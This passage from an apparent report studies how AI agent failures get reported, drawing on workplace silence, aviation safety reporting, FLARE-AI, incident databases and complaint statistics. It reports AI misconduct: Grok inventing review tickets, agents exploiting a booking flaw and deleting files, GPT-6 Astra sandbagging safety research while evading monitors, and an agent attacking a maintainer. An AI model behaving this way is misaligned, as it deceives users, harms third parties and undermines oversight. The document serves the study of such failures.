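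Fear may lead people to overestimate the danger of speaking up because, as Milliken and colleagues point out, frightened people more easily recall things that confirm their fear. Others keep quiet without feeling afraid. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used interviews and surveys to study the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Measures of five such beliefs helped predict silence even after accounting for other factors. They write that people sometimes experience reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*).

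The blog post *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists five beliefs that keep people quiet at work. People assume that a boss will identify with whatever they criticise. They think they need solid data or a solution before they speak, and that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss. They also expect speaking up to have negative consequences.

An accounts clerk might approve a batch of payments prepared by an AI agent, one of which goes to the wrong supplier. The clerk may fear looking careless, since the approval is on record. Even a clerk with a forgiving manager may stay silent, because they can't explain why the agent chose that supplier and so have no solid data. Writing to the agent's developer would mean going over the manager's head. The easiest course is to recover the money quietly. The firm loses nothing that time, but neither it nor the developer learns that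 the agent confuses suppliers.

### Workers who hide their use of AI

Workers who used an agent without permission have another reason to keep quiet, because reporting what it did means admitting that they used it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites two surveys. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

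These figures cover hidden use of AI tools in general, not hidden mistakes by agents. Someone who doesn't mention that a chatbot polished an email may still speak up if an agent deletes a client's files. But the surveys suggest that many workers would have to make an awkward admission about their own AI use before they could report a problem. Some may not know whether they have broken a rule. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites an IBM study in which only 37% of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect its unsanctioned use.

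In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some participants described secretly using generative AI at companies that prohibited it. They were unwilling to give up a tool that made them more productive, especially given their disability. One asked, "Do I use it behind the scenes", weighing secrecy against keeping the job. A worker in this position who complained about the tool could be disciplined and lose access to it.

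Managers can face the same problem. One participant, who sometimes supervises other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use as long as it seemed responsible and seemed to improve the work. If an agent then causes harm, a manager who tolerated its use also has a reason not to pass on a complaint about it.

### How aviation persuaded people to report

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a Virginia mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

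In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a national reporting programme and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, recalls that people in aviation had misgivings because the FAA could also punish them. The FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which had no such power, to take over. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 and still runs it, largely with FAA money.

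NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's rules describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an incident online or on paper. A strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. NASA refers crimes to the Department of Justice and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names still attached. The FAA receives both.
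3. For other reports, an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA returns the strip with a time stamp, as proof that the person reported, and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove any other details that could identify the people involved.
5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals. If a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it.

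For a short time NASA knows who the reporter is, so it can ask questions and send a reply, which it couldn't do with a fully anonymous report. Reporters may also need the returned strip to claim protection from the FAA.

Reynard, who directed the system, distinguishes two kinds of protection. Use immunity means that the FAA can't use a report, or anything derived from it, to take action against someone. Transactional immunity protects the reporter from a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), this second protection applies only if:

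- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still record that a violation occurred, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence. Reynard thinks a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

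Reporters also see results. Early on, NASA sent each of them a letter of thanks and its safety newsletter along with the strip, because people stop reporting when they see no value in it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at over 2.3 million. But not everyone who made these reports chose to go to NASA instead of their employer. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, NASA estimated that airlines would forward 107,100 of about 126,000 aviation reports a year (85%) from their own reporting systems.

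This makes it harder to say which part of the design matters most. The FAA's first programme offered protection from discipline, but people still distrusted it, which suggests that independence was important. Yet airline staff now file many reports with their own companies, often through programmes in which the FAA offers limited immunity by agreement with the airline and the pilots' union. For many staff, protection they trust may be enough to get them to report, even without an independent body to receive the reports. NASA warns, though, that people may be less frank in company systems and that companies may suppress reports that make them look bad.

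### What the reports can't show

NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports aren't a representative sample of incidents. In February 2026 it received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. Pilots may have filed more because there are more of them, because they know the system better, or because they have more to gain from immunity, so the counts don't show how many problems each group ran into. Total reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall isn't evidence that flying became safer.

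NASA doesn't verify the reports either, and the FAA notes that some people may file one to reduce their own blame. The FAA generally advises against using the data to work out trends or the distribution of incidents, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. An employer should be just as careful with reports about agents, because the department that sends the most may have the worst agent or may just have staff who are less afraid to tell their manager.

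### What could an employer or AI developer copy?

An employer could adopt use immunity immediately by promising never to use employees' own reports about an agent to discipline them. It could also waive discipline for honest mistakes reported within 10 days, such as a clerk approving the wrong payment.

The waiver would not cover a worker who knowingly broke a ban on AI, because aviation's version excludes deliberate violations. An employer that wants to hear from such workers would have to forgive the unauthorised use itself, at least for a time. That could weaken a ban that exists for good reason. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI tools after employees uploaded confidential source code to a chatbot. The FAA faced a similar trade-off and narrowed its waiver in 1979. Reynard says the general view was that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended the whole programme.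 Use immunity alone may be a reasonable compromise. The employer could not use the worker's report against them, but could still act if it discovered the unauthorised use independently.

Reporters would be harder to keep anonymous than in aviation. If only one person in an office runs the agent that pays suppliers, a report about a wrong payment identifies that person even without a name. The agent's activity log makes a report much more useful, but it also shows whose account was involved. Someone outside the team could read the log and pass on only a description of the fault, though a small firm may have nobody suitable.

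A developer could take reports directly from workers whose employers had bought its agent, and keep the workers' names from those employers. But the developer can't stop an employer from punishing a worker whom the employer identifies, and some employers would treat the report as a leak of confidential information. The developer could try to address both problems in the sales contract, much as airlines, unions and the FAA agree terms for company programmes. A large developer should be able to afford this, since NASA spends about $3 million a year on processing aviation reports, or roughly $24 each.

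People's belief that reporting is futile may be easier to address than their fear of it. A developer could tell each reporter what it found and publish the faults it had fixed, as NASA does with its newsletter and alerts. Immunity matters most to people who think they might get caught. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that air traffic control may have noticed, but a worker who has quietly corrected an agent's mistake may reasonably expect that nobody will ever look. For that worker, staying silent is still safer than reporting, even with a promise of immunity.

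## Where can users complain now, and what have complaints caught?

Users can report an agent's mistake through several channels, and the choice affects who can act on the report. The easiest channels are inside the product. Chatbots and agents usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, some coding agents have a command for reporting bugs, and most companies offer customer support. These complaints go to the company that runs the agent, and outsiders can't see how many it receives or what it does about them.

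Many users complain first to the agent itself, and the complaint may go no further. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave false assurances for months about edits submitted to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. It invented ticket numbers, a review queue and human teams that would respond within 48 to 72 hours, though it had no access to any such system.

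A post on social media can reach other users, journalists and sometimes the company. When Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's database, the news broke on X, and the attention forced Replit to update the agent. Robb's posts about Muse also got a quick response. But the same complaint from someone without an audience may reach nobody.

Public incident databases keep a more lasting record. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a case can take days, weeks or even months to appear in databases like this one. Researchers can then study the entries together. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to sort incidents into categories, though sorting can't make up for incidents that nobody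 submitted.

Occasionally a database includes harm to someone who wasn't using the agent. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was trying to book gym classes for its user. It found a security flaw in the booking software and removed another member from a waiting list. The agent later apologised but couldn't restore the person's place, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). As with the spa booking, the person harmed would have had no obvious way to tell that an agent was responsible.

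### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Security researchers have long had formal ways to report software faults, and several organisations now accept reports about AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The table shows seven of them.

| System | What it accepts | Anonymous reports? | Required fields |
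|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 |
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 |
| CISA (a US cybersecurity agency) | Security incidents | No | 18–20 |
| MITRE ATLAS (a security knowledge base) | All incidents | No | 15 |
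| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Yes | 7 |

Three of the four developers' forms accept only vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could lead to harm, usually because an attacker could exploit them. The forms are therefore of little use to someone whose agent has mistakenly deleted the family photos. That person could still press thumbs-down or contact customer support, but Longpre and colleagues did not examine those channels.

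The forms are also hard to find. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about existing options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lay users are unlikely to know more. Even someone who finds a form may not know which company to complain to, because one company's model often runs inside another company's product. A programmer who uses Claude in Cursor, for example, could reasonably complain to either Anthropic or Cursor.

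A complaint to one company may not help users of another. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect several models. Someone who wants to warn all the developers has to fill in a different form for each. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

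### How far does FLARE-AI work?

FLARE-AI is a free website that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built to replace this repeated form-filling with a single report. Anyone can use it to report a problem with any general-purpose AI system. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
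2. If it does involve such material, the site directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
3. Otherwise, the site asks only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
4. The site produces a report in a standard format that software can read, and suggests developers, security bodies and databases that should receive it.
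5. The reporter downloads the report and chooses where to send it.

When the site launched as a demo on 1 July 2026, it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to accept them. For the rest, it listed the recipients and produced a file for the reporter to send. Zhu and colleagues said they were working to connect the remaining organisations.

One planned recipient of FLARE-AI reports is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long coordinated responses to software vulnerabilities. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a public identification number so that users of the affected software can look it up. This process would be more useful for a flaw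 that attackers could exploit in many products than for an individual complaint, such as an agent paying the wrong person.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on FLARE-AI's design, including developers, academics, security groups and incident databases. The groups they list don't include ordinary users. They tested prototypes on security researchers, who used them to report flaws they had already found. The researchers' feedback led to clearer terms and more "unknown" options, which should also help lay users. Nobody has yet measured whether the site leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

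### What the law provides

FLARE-AI is not a legal compliance tool, and it doesn't format reports for particular regulators. Companies and members of the public who want to report to a regulator have to do so separately, and the rules for companies differ from those for the public.

In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to:

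- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A company normally has 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to a national authority. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

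Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the national authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article doesn't guarantee a remedy. The complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, not just a bad result. An agent's order of 72 unwanted eggs probably isn't a breach. A European buyer who stood outside an empty flat because of an agent's messages might have a better case, since another article generally requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI.

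Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But Article 73 depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, and during 2026 EU lawmakers moved to postpone those rules until at least December 2027. Companies may therefore have little to report under Article 73 before then. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

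California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". Developers must report one within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The public can use the Californian channel, but few ordinary complaints would qualify as critical safety incidents. These include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, which a user is unlikely to know about. People can take less serious problems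 to consumer agencies, but, as the surveys of fraud victims showed, hardly anyone does.

### Faults that users found first

Most complaints known to have changed an AI system went through social media or the developer's own channels. One of the fastest responses was to complaints about a flattering version of GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI released the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and users spent the weekend posting examples of absurd praise. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

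Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The users who later complained were in effect repeating the testers' warning. Their complaints also contradicted other users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had used in training the update and thought had contributed to the flattery.

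According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025, but the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. The reports continued and became more frequent, and in late August Anthropic opened an investigation. It found three separate faults in the systems that run its models and began correcting them in early September.

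One fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. A change on 29 August greatly increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Another fault occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

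These faults produced a confusing set of complaints, partly because different faults affected different models and platforms. Once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it also tended to send the next ones there, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and each group had reason to doubt the other. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated errors. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Complaints provided both the warning and some of the evidence for investigating it.

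OpenAI resolved a similar complaint about its coding agent, Codex, much more quickly in 2026. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* recounts that on 15 May Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, acknowledged reports that the GPT-5.5 model was performing worse for some users. The next morning he said his team had found and fixed two problems that could explain the decline over roughly the previous 48 hours. OpenAI published no formal analysis, so outsiders can't tell how much the complaints helped or whether its own monitoring would have found the problems just as quickly.

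### The files that GPT-5.6 deleted

Complaints about GPT-5.6 concerned its actions rather than poor answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, introduces Sol as the most capable of three new models. Within days, developers were posting that Sol had deleted their files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes three separate complaints about lost files or live data. One developer said the damage began after the agent had finished the task.

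By 16 July, OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and, according to Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026), found that the deletions most commonly happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers and switched off its protections. These included the sandbox, which limits what an agent can change, and an automatic review of its actions. The agent would try to set up a temporary folder by changing a setting called HOME, which normally tells programs where the user's personal files are. It would then mistakenly delete the user's real home folder.

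A few complaints were enough because each was so informative. A missing home folder is hard to overlook, and a developer can often find the command that removed it. A less technical user might have blamed the computer. Such users may also be less likely to run a coding agent with its protections off, or to realise that they have.

Ticong reports that OpenAI had documented behaviour related to the complaints in its tests before release, and the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also mentions prior warnings. The complaints added evidence that the problem was happening to real users, and described the circumstances in which it happened. Developers who already know about a risk can still learn from complaints that they have underestimated it.

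The case also shows how the scale of a problem can become unclear as a complaint passes from one channel to another. The OECD's entry, which AI wrote from news coverage, describes reports from multiple developers and refers to affected users "globally". That could mean three developers in different countries or thousands of people. Neither the entry nor OpenAI's explanation gives the number of users who lost files.

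### What staff saw and relatives reported

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without saying so. OpenAI found the problem internally. Its staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. In matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

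This supports the idea that people can notice what monitors overlook, but these people worked at an AI company and were not lay users. They knew what a good solution looked like and could tell a real obstacle from an invented one. They could also run the same kind of task under two descriptions, which nobody would do with an ordinary request. A user who saw the agent fail one task would have learned very little, because the agent failed most of the graded items under either description.

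Relatives of ChatGPT users raised a different problem on Reddit in 2025. Around the end of April, a woman wrote that her partner had come to believe ChatGPT was giving him the answers to the universe. Other people replied to her post, titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis", with similar stories about husbands, wives and friends. Klee's Rolling Stone article *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (2025) described several of these cases a few days later.

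OpenAI withdrew its flattering update at about the same time, which may have helped some of these people. But the company did not say publicly until early August, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In late October it announced further changes to the model and estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. OpenAI obtained this estimate by analysing conversations, not by counting complaints.

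OpenAI acted on complaints about flattery within three days, but took about three months to publicly acknowledge the delusions. The comparison isn't entirely fair to OpenAI. It could remove much of the flattery by going back to the previous version, but delusions can develop over weeks of conversation, and no single update had obviously caused them. The company also consulted mental health experts about how the model should respond, which takes time.

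The complaints were also harder to use. The people affected were unlikely to notice anything wrong, and their relatives usually had neither the conversations nor a button for reporting them, so they posted on Reddit. Many of these posts asked for advice, and a company that searched only for bug reports would have missed them.

### Searching social media for complaints

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects complaints about AI systems that people post on social media. It runs this project, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory looks for scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't want. It also includes related behaviour that isn't covert, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

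Shaffer Shane and colleagues developed the method using posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. They used one language model to discard clearly irrelevant posts and another, Claude Opus 4.6, to score the evidence in the rest from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that scheming or related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. Finally, they combined posts about the same event.

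| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 of the posts. Claude's scores agreed with the experts' combined judgement slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But the experts and Claude saw only what the user had posted, so they usually couldn't check whether a screenshot was genuine or whether the user had left out an instruction that explained the agent's behaviour. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to reduce these risks by telling Claude to choose the lower score when in doubt, and 516 of the 698 incidents scored only 5.

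Many of the incidents would be familiar to people who use coding agents. Agents deleted databases, published code without permission and claimed to have saved files that they hadn't. One agent archived or deleted hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that in the more harmful cases, the agent may have misunderstood its instructions. That possibility matters for the study of scheming, but a user who has lost a database has good reason to complain either way.

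The only incident to score 8 was reported by someone who wasn't using the agent. The agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, and a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping", and Shambaugh wrote his own account of what happened. Unlike the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list, he could point to a public attack and knew that an agent had written it.

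The observatory found far more of these incidents than existing databases had. The AI Incident Database, for example, contained only a small fraction of them, probably because few would make the news. Searching for posts also means users don't have to find a form. They only have to post about something strange, which many already do.

### Why the counts are not rates

The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, an increase of 4.9 times. In July 2026 the observatory recorded 306, up from 158 in June, according to 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). It would be easy to conclude that agents were becoming much less obedient. But the number of incidents that the observatory finds depends on several things besides how agents behave:

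incidents found = tasks given to agents × share of tasks that go wrong × share of those that users notice and post × share of those posts that the search finds

Suppose that in one month people give agents 10 million tasks and one in 10,000 goes wrong, for a total of 1,000 failures. If users post about 1% of them and the search finds every post, the observatory counts 10 incidents. A few months later, people give agents 30 million tasks and post about 1.6% of failures. The observatory now counts 48 incidents, nearly five times as many, even though the failure rate hasn't changed. These figures are invented, but the use of agents did grow during the five-month study. Several agent products came out in that time, including OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can run themselves.

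Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for some of this. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7 times, and posts that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction rose 1.3 times, so the increase in incidents does not come only from more people complaining about AI on X. But neither comparison measures how much people were using agents. Someone who switches from a chatbot to an agent may complain no more often, but is more likely to complain about deleted files than wrong answers. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use or changes in reporting could explain the rise.

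News coverage can also raise the count. Combining posts about the same event stops one famous incident from being counted many times, but it doesn't remove other incidents that people post because they read about the famous one. The GPT-5.6 deletions and OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face both came in July 2026. Either could have contributed to the jump from June by encouraging people to share experiences they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

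The observatory's count also depends on people's posting habits. Its search covers only posts with an image or a link to a chat, so it misses failures that users describe only in words. The count will rise if more people attach screenshots, even if nothing else changes, and fall if people get used to agents' mistakes and stop posting about them. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of the cases from 2026. One bad update to a coding tool could therefore raise the count sharply, while a holiday-booking agent could become much worse without affecting it.

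According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), the observatory cautions that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about problems. It also thinks its counts are probably too low. The total can be far below the real number of incidents even if the increase exaggerates how much worse agents have become.

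Even the observatory's own figures are hard to compare. The earlier study counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, or about 10 a day, which is almost exactly the daily rate in July. InternetUA reports that the centre described the latest two months as a record, but unless the observatory changed its method between the two counts, July only returned to the late-winter level after a quieter June.

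Other databases count incidents differently. The OECD's monitor covers the observatory's July findings, a collection of more than 300 incidents, in one entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Comparing the number of entries in 2026 with an earlier year would therefore measure the habits of journalists and database editors as much as the behaviour of agents.

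## What can be inferred from complaint numbers when most harm goes unreported?

A developer that releases an agent and hears no complaints can't conclude that the agent did no harm. But the silence is still evidence, and its strength depends on the number of tasks and the capture rate. Let N be the number of tasks, h the share of tasks in which the agent does a certain kind of harm, and r the capture rate for that harm. Each task then has a chance of h × r of leading to a complaint. If the tasks are independent:

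chance of no complaints = (1 − h × r)^N ≈ exp(−N × h × r)

This chance falls to 5% when N × h × r is about 3. A developer that has heard nothing can therefore say with 95% confidence that:

h ≤ 3 ÷ (N × r)

The table applies this limit to an agent that has done a million tasks without a complaint.

| Capture rate | Harmful acts that are consistent with silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | Up to 3 |
| 10% | Up to 30 |
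| 1% | Up to 300 |
| 0.1% | Up to 3,000 |
| 0% | Any number |

Medical researchers know the first row as the rule of three. If none of the n patients in a trial has a certain side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Voluntary reporting is much less thorough than a trial. *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting* (Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues, 1992) calculates how the chance of discovering a new side effect through voluntary reports depends on the reporting rate.

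The limit assumes that each harmful act has an independent chance of leading to a complaint. If 300 harmful acts happen to 300 people, each with a 1% chance of complaining, the chance that nobody complains is about 5%. If the same 300 acts happen to three people, each with a 1% chance of complaining about every act and a 99% chance of complaining about none, the chance that nobody complains is about 97%. A few heavy users, or one company that runs the agent thousands of times, could produce this clustering.

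The developer also has to know the capture rate r, which varies with the kind of harm. A lack of complaints is therefore reassuring about unwanted deliveries but uninformative about privacy breaches that leave no trace. The developer can make a lack of complaints more informative by asking users directly whether anything went wrong. If that raised r from 1% to 20%, the upper bound on harmful acts after a million tasks without a complaint would be 15 instead of 300.

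### A range from a few complaints

Once some complaints arrive, they can set a lower limit on the harm as well as an upper one. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, derived both for drugs. In terms of agents, the limits are:

lower limit = complaints about the harm ÷ all tasks

upper limit = complaints about the harm ÷ all complaints

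The lower limit holds as long as the complaints are genuine and nobody has counted the same harm twice. The share of complaints that concern deleted files can serve as an upper limit. If every task caused exactly one problem and people reported all problems equally readily, this share would equal the share of tasks in which the agent deleted files. If there are fewer problems than tasks, or people report deleted files more readily than other problems, the share of complaints will be higher than the true rate.

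Caster and colleagues tried this on Pandemrix, a 2009 pandemic flu vaccine suspected of causing narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in young people. In Finland, 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 received the vaccine. By mid-August 2010, the authorities had received 177 reports about the vaccine in this age group, one of which mentioned narcolepsy. The limits are therefore 1 in 688,566 and 1 in 177, or about 1.5 and 5,650 cases per million. An epidemiological study later found 46 cases, or 67 per million. The range contained this figure, but its upper end was almost 4,000 times its lower end.

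Multiplying the complaints by a standard factor would be simpler but less safe. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests multiplying the number of cases by up to 10 to check whether under-reporting could change a conclusion. In Finland, that would have given at most 10 cases, less than a quarter of the number researchers found. Across drug studies, the median under-reporting rate is 94%, which implies a factor of about 17.

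For agents, the upper limit can be wrong for severe failures, where a developer most needs it. It assumes that people report the harm in question at least as readily as other problems. Caster and colleagues expect this of serious drug reactions, but experienced agent users thought that severe failures would be harder to notice. If users seldom discover privacy breaches, the share of complaints about them could be lower than the true rate, though the lower limit would still hold.

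### Comparing shares of complaints

A developer may care less about the exact rate of harm than about whether a new version is worse than the others. Comparing complaint counts is risky even if people use the versions equally often. In *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert-Bitter, Begaud and colleagues warn that under-reporting undermines such comparisons between drugs, especially when its extent may differ between them. The first people to try a new version may also be quicker to complain.

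Drug regulators often compare shares of reports instead. The proportional reporting ratio is:

(share of reports about one drug that mention a reaction) ÷ (share of reports about other drugs that mention it)

The same calculation works for versions of an agent. These figures are invented:

| | Complaints about deleted files | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 400 | 10% |
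| Other versions | 60 | 3,000 | 2% |

The ratio is 10% ÷ 2%, or 5. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 7.4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In drug safety, the established criteria for a signal include a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared value of at least 4, according to *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*. Chi-squared, which measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if the two shares were equal, is about 79 here.

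Comparing shares cancels out some differences in reporting. If users of the new version are twice as likely to complain about everything, 20 complaints out of 200 become 40 out of 400, and the share is still 10%. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) works out which differences cancel in a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio. In the example, this is (40 ÷ 360) ÷ (60 ÷ 2,940), or about 5.4. The ratio stays the same if people under-report all reactions, all reactions to one drug, or one reaction whatever the drug. It becomes misleading if people are unusually likely or unlikely to report a particular reaction to a particular drug.

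Doctors and patients, for example, rarely report hair loss after chemotherapy, because they accept it as part of treating cancer. They report it relatively often after terbinafine, an antifungal drug that people usually take to improve the look of their nails. Users may likewise tolerate more harm from some agents than from others. A programmer trying out an experimental coding agent may accept a deleted file that would anger someone who had asked a photo organiser to tidy an album.

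The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. Suppose an earlier version drew 40 complaints about deleted files and 1,960 about other things, so deleted files made up 2% of the total. If the developer fixes most of the other problems and those complaints fall to 360, the share rises to 10%, although the agent deletes no more files than before. Other complaints can also hide a real increase in deletions, an effect drug researchers call masking. If a new version deletes more files but also has an irritating tone that prompts 1,600 extra complaints, 40 complaints about deletions will again be only 2% of the total.

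A ratio of 5 therefore doesn't mean that the new version deletes files five times as often. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* says that such comparisons can generate hypotheses but can't measure the real risk or establish a cause. Experts can also misjudge the cause of a single case. In a trial described in *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, investigators who didn't know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to it, but three of those patients had received a placebo. A developer is better placed because it can check its activity logs, and it can at least use the ratio to decide which ones to read first.

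### How publicity changes the counts

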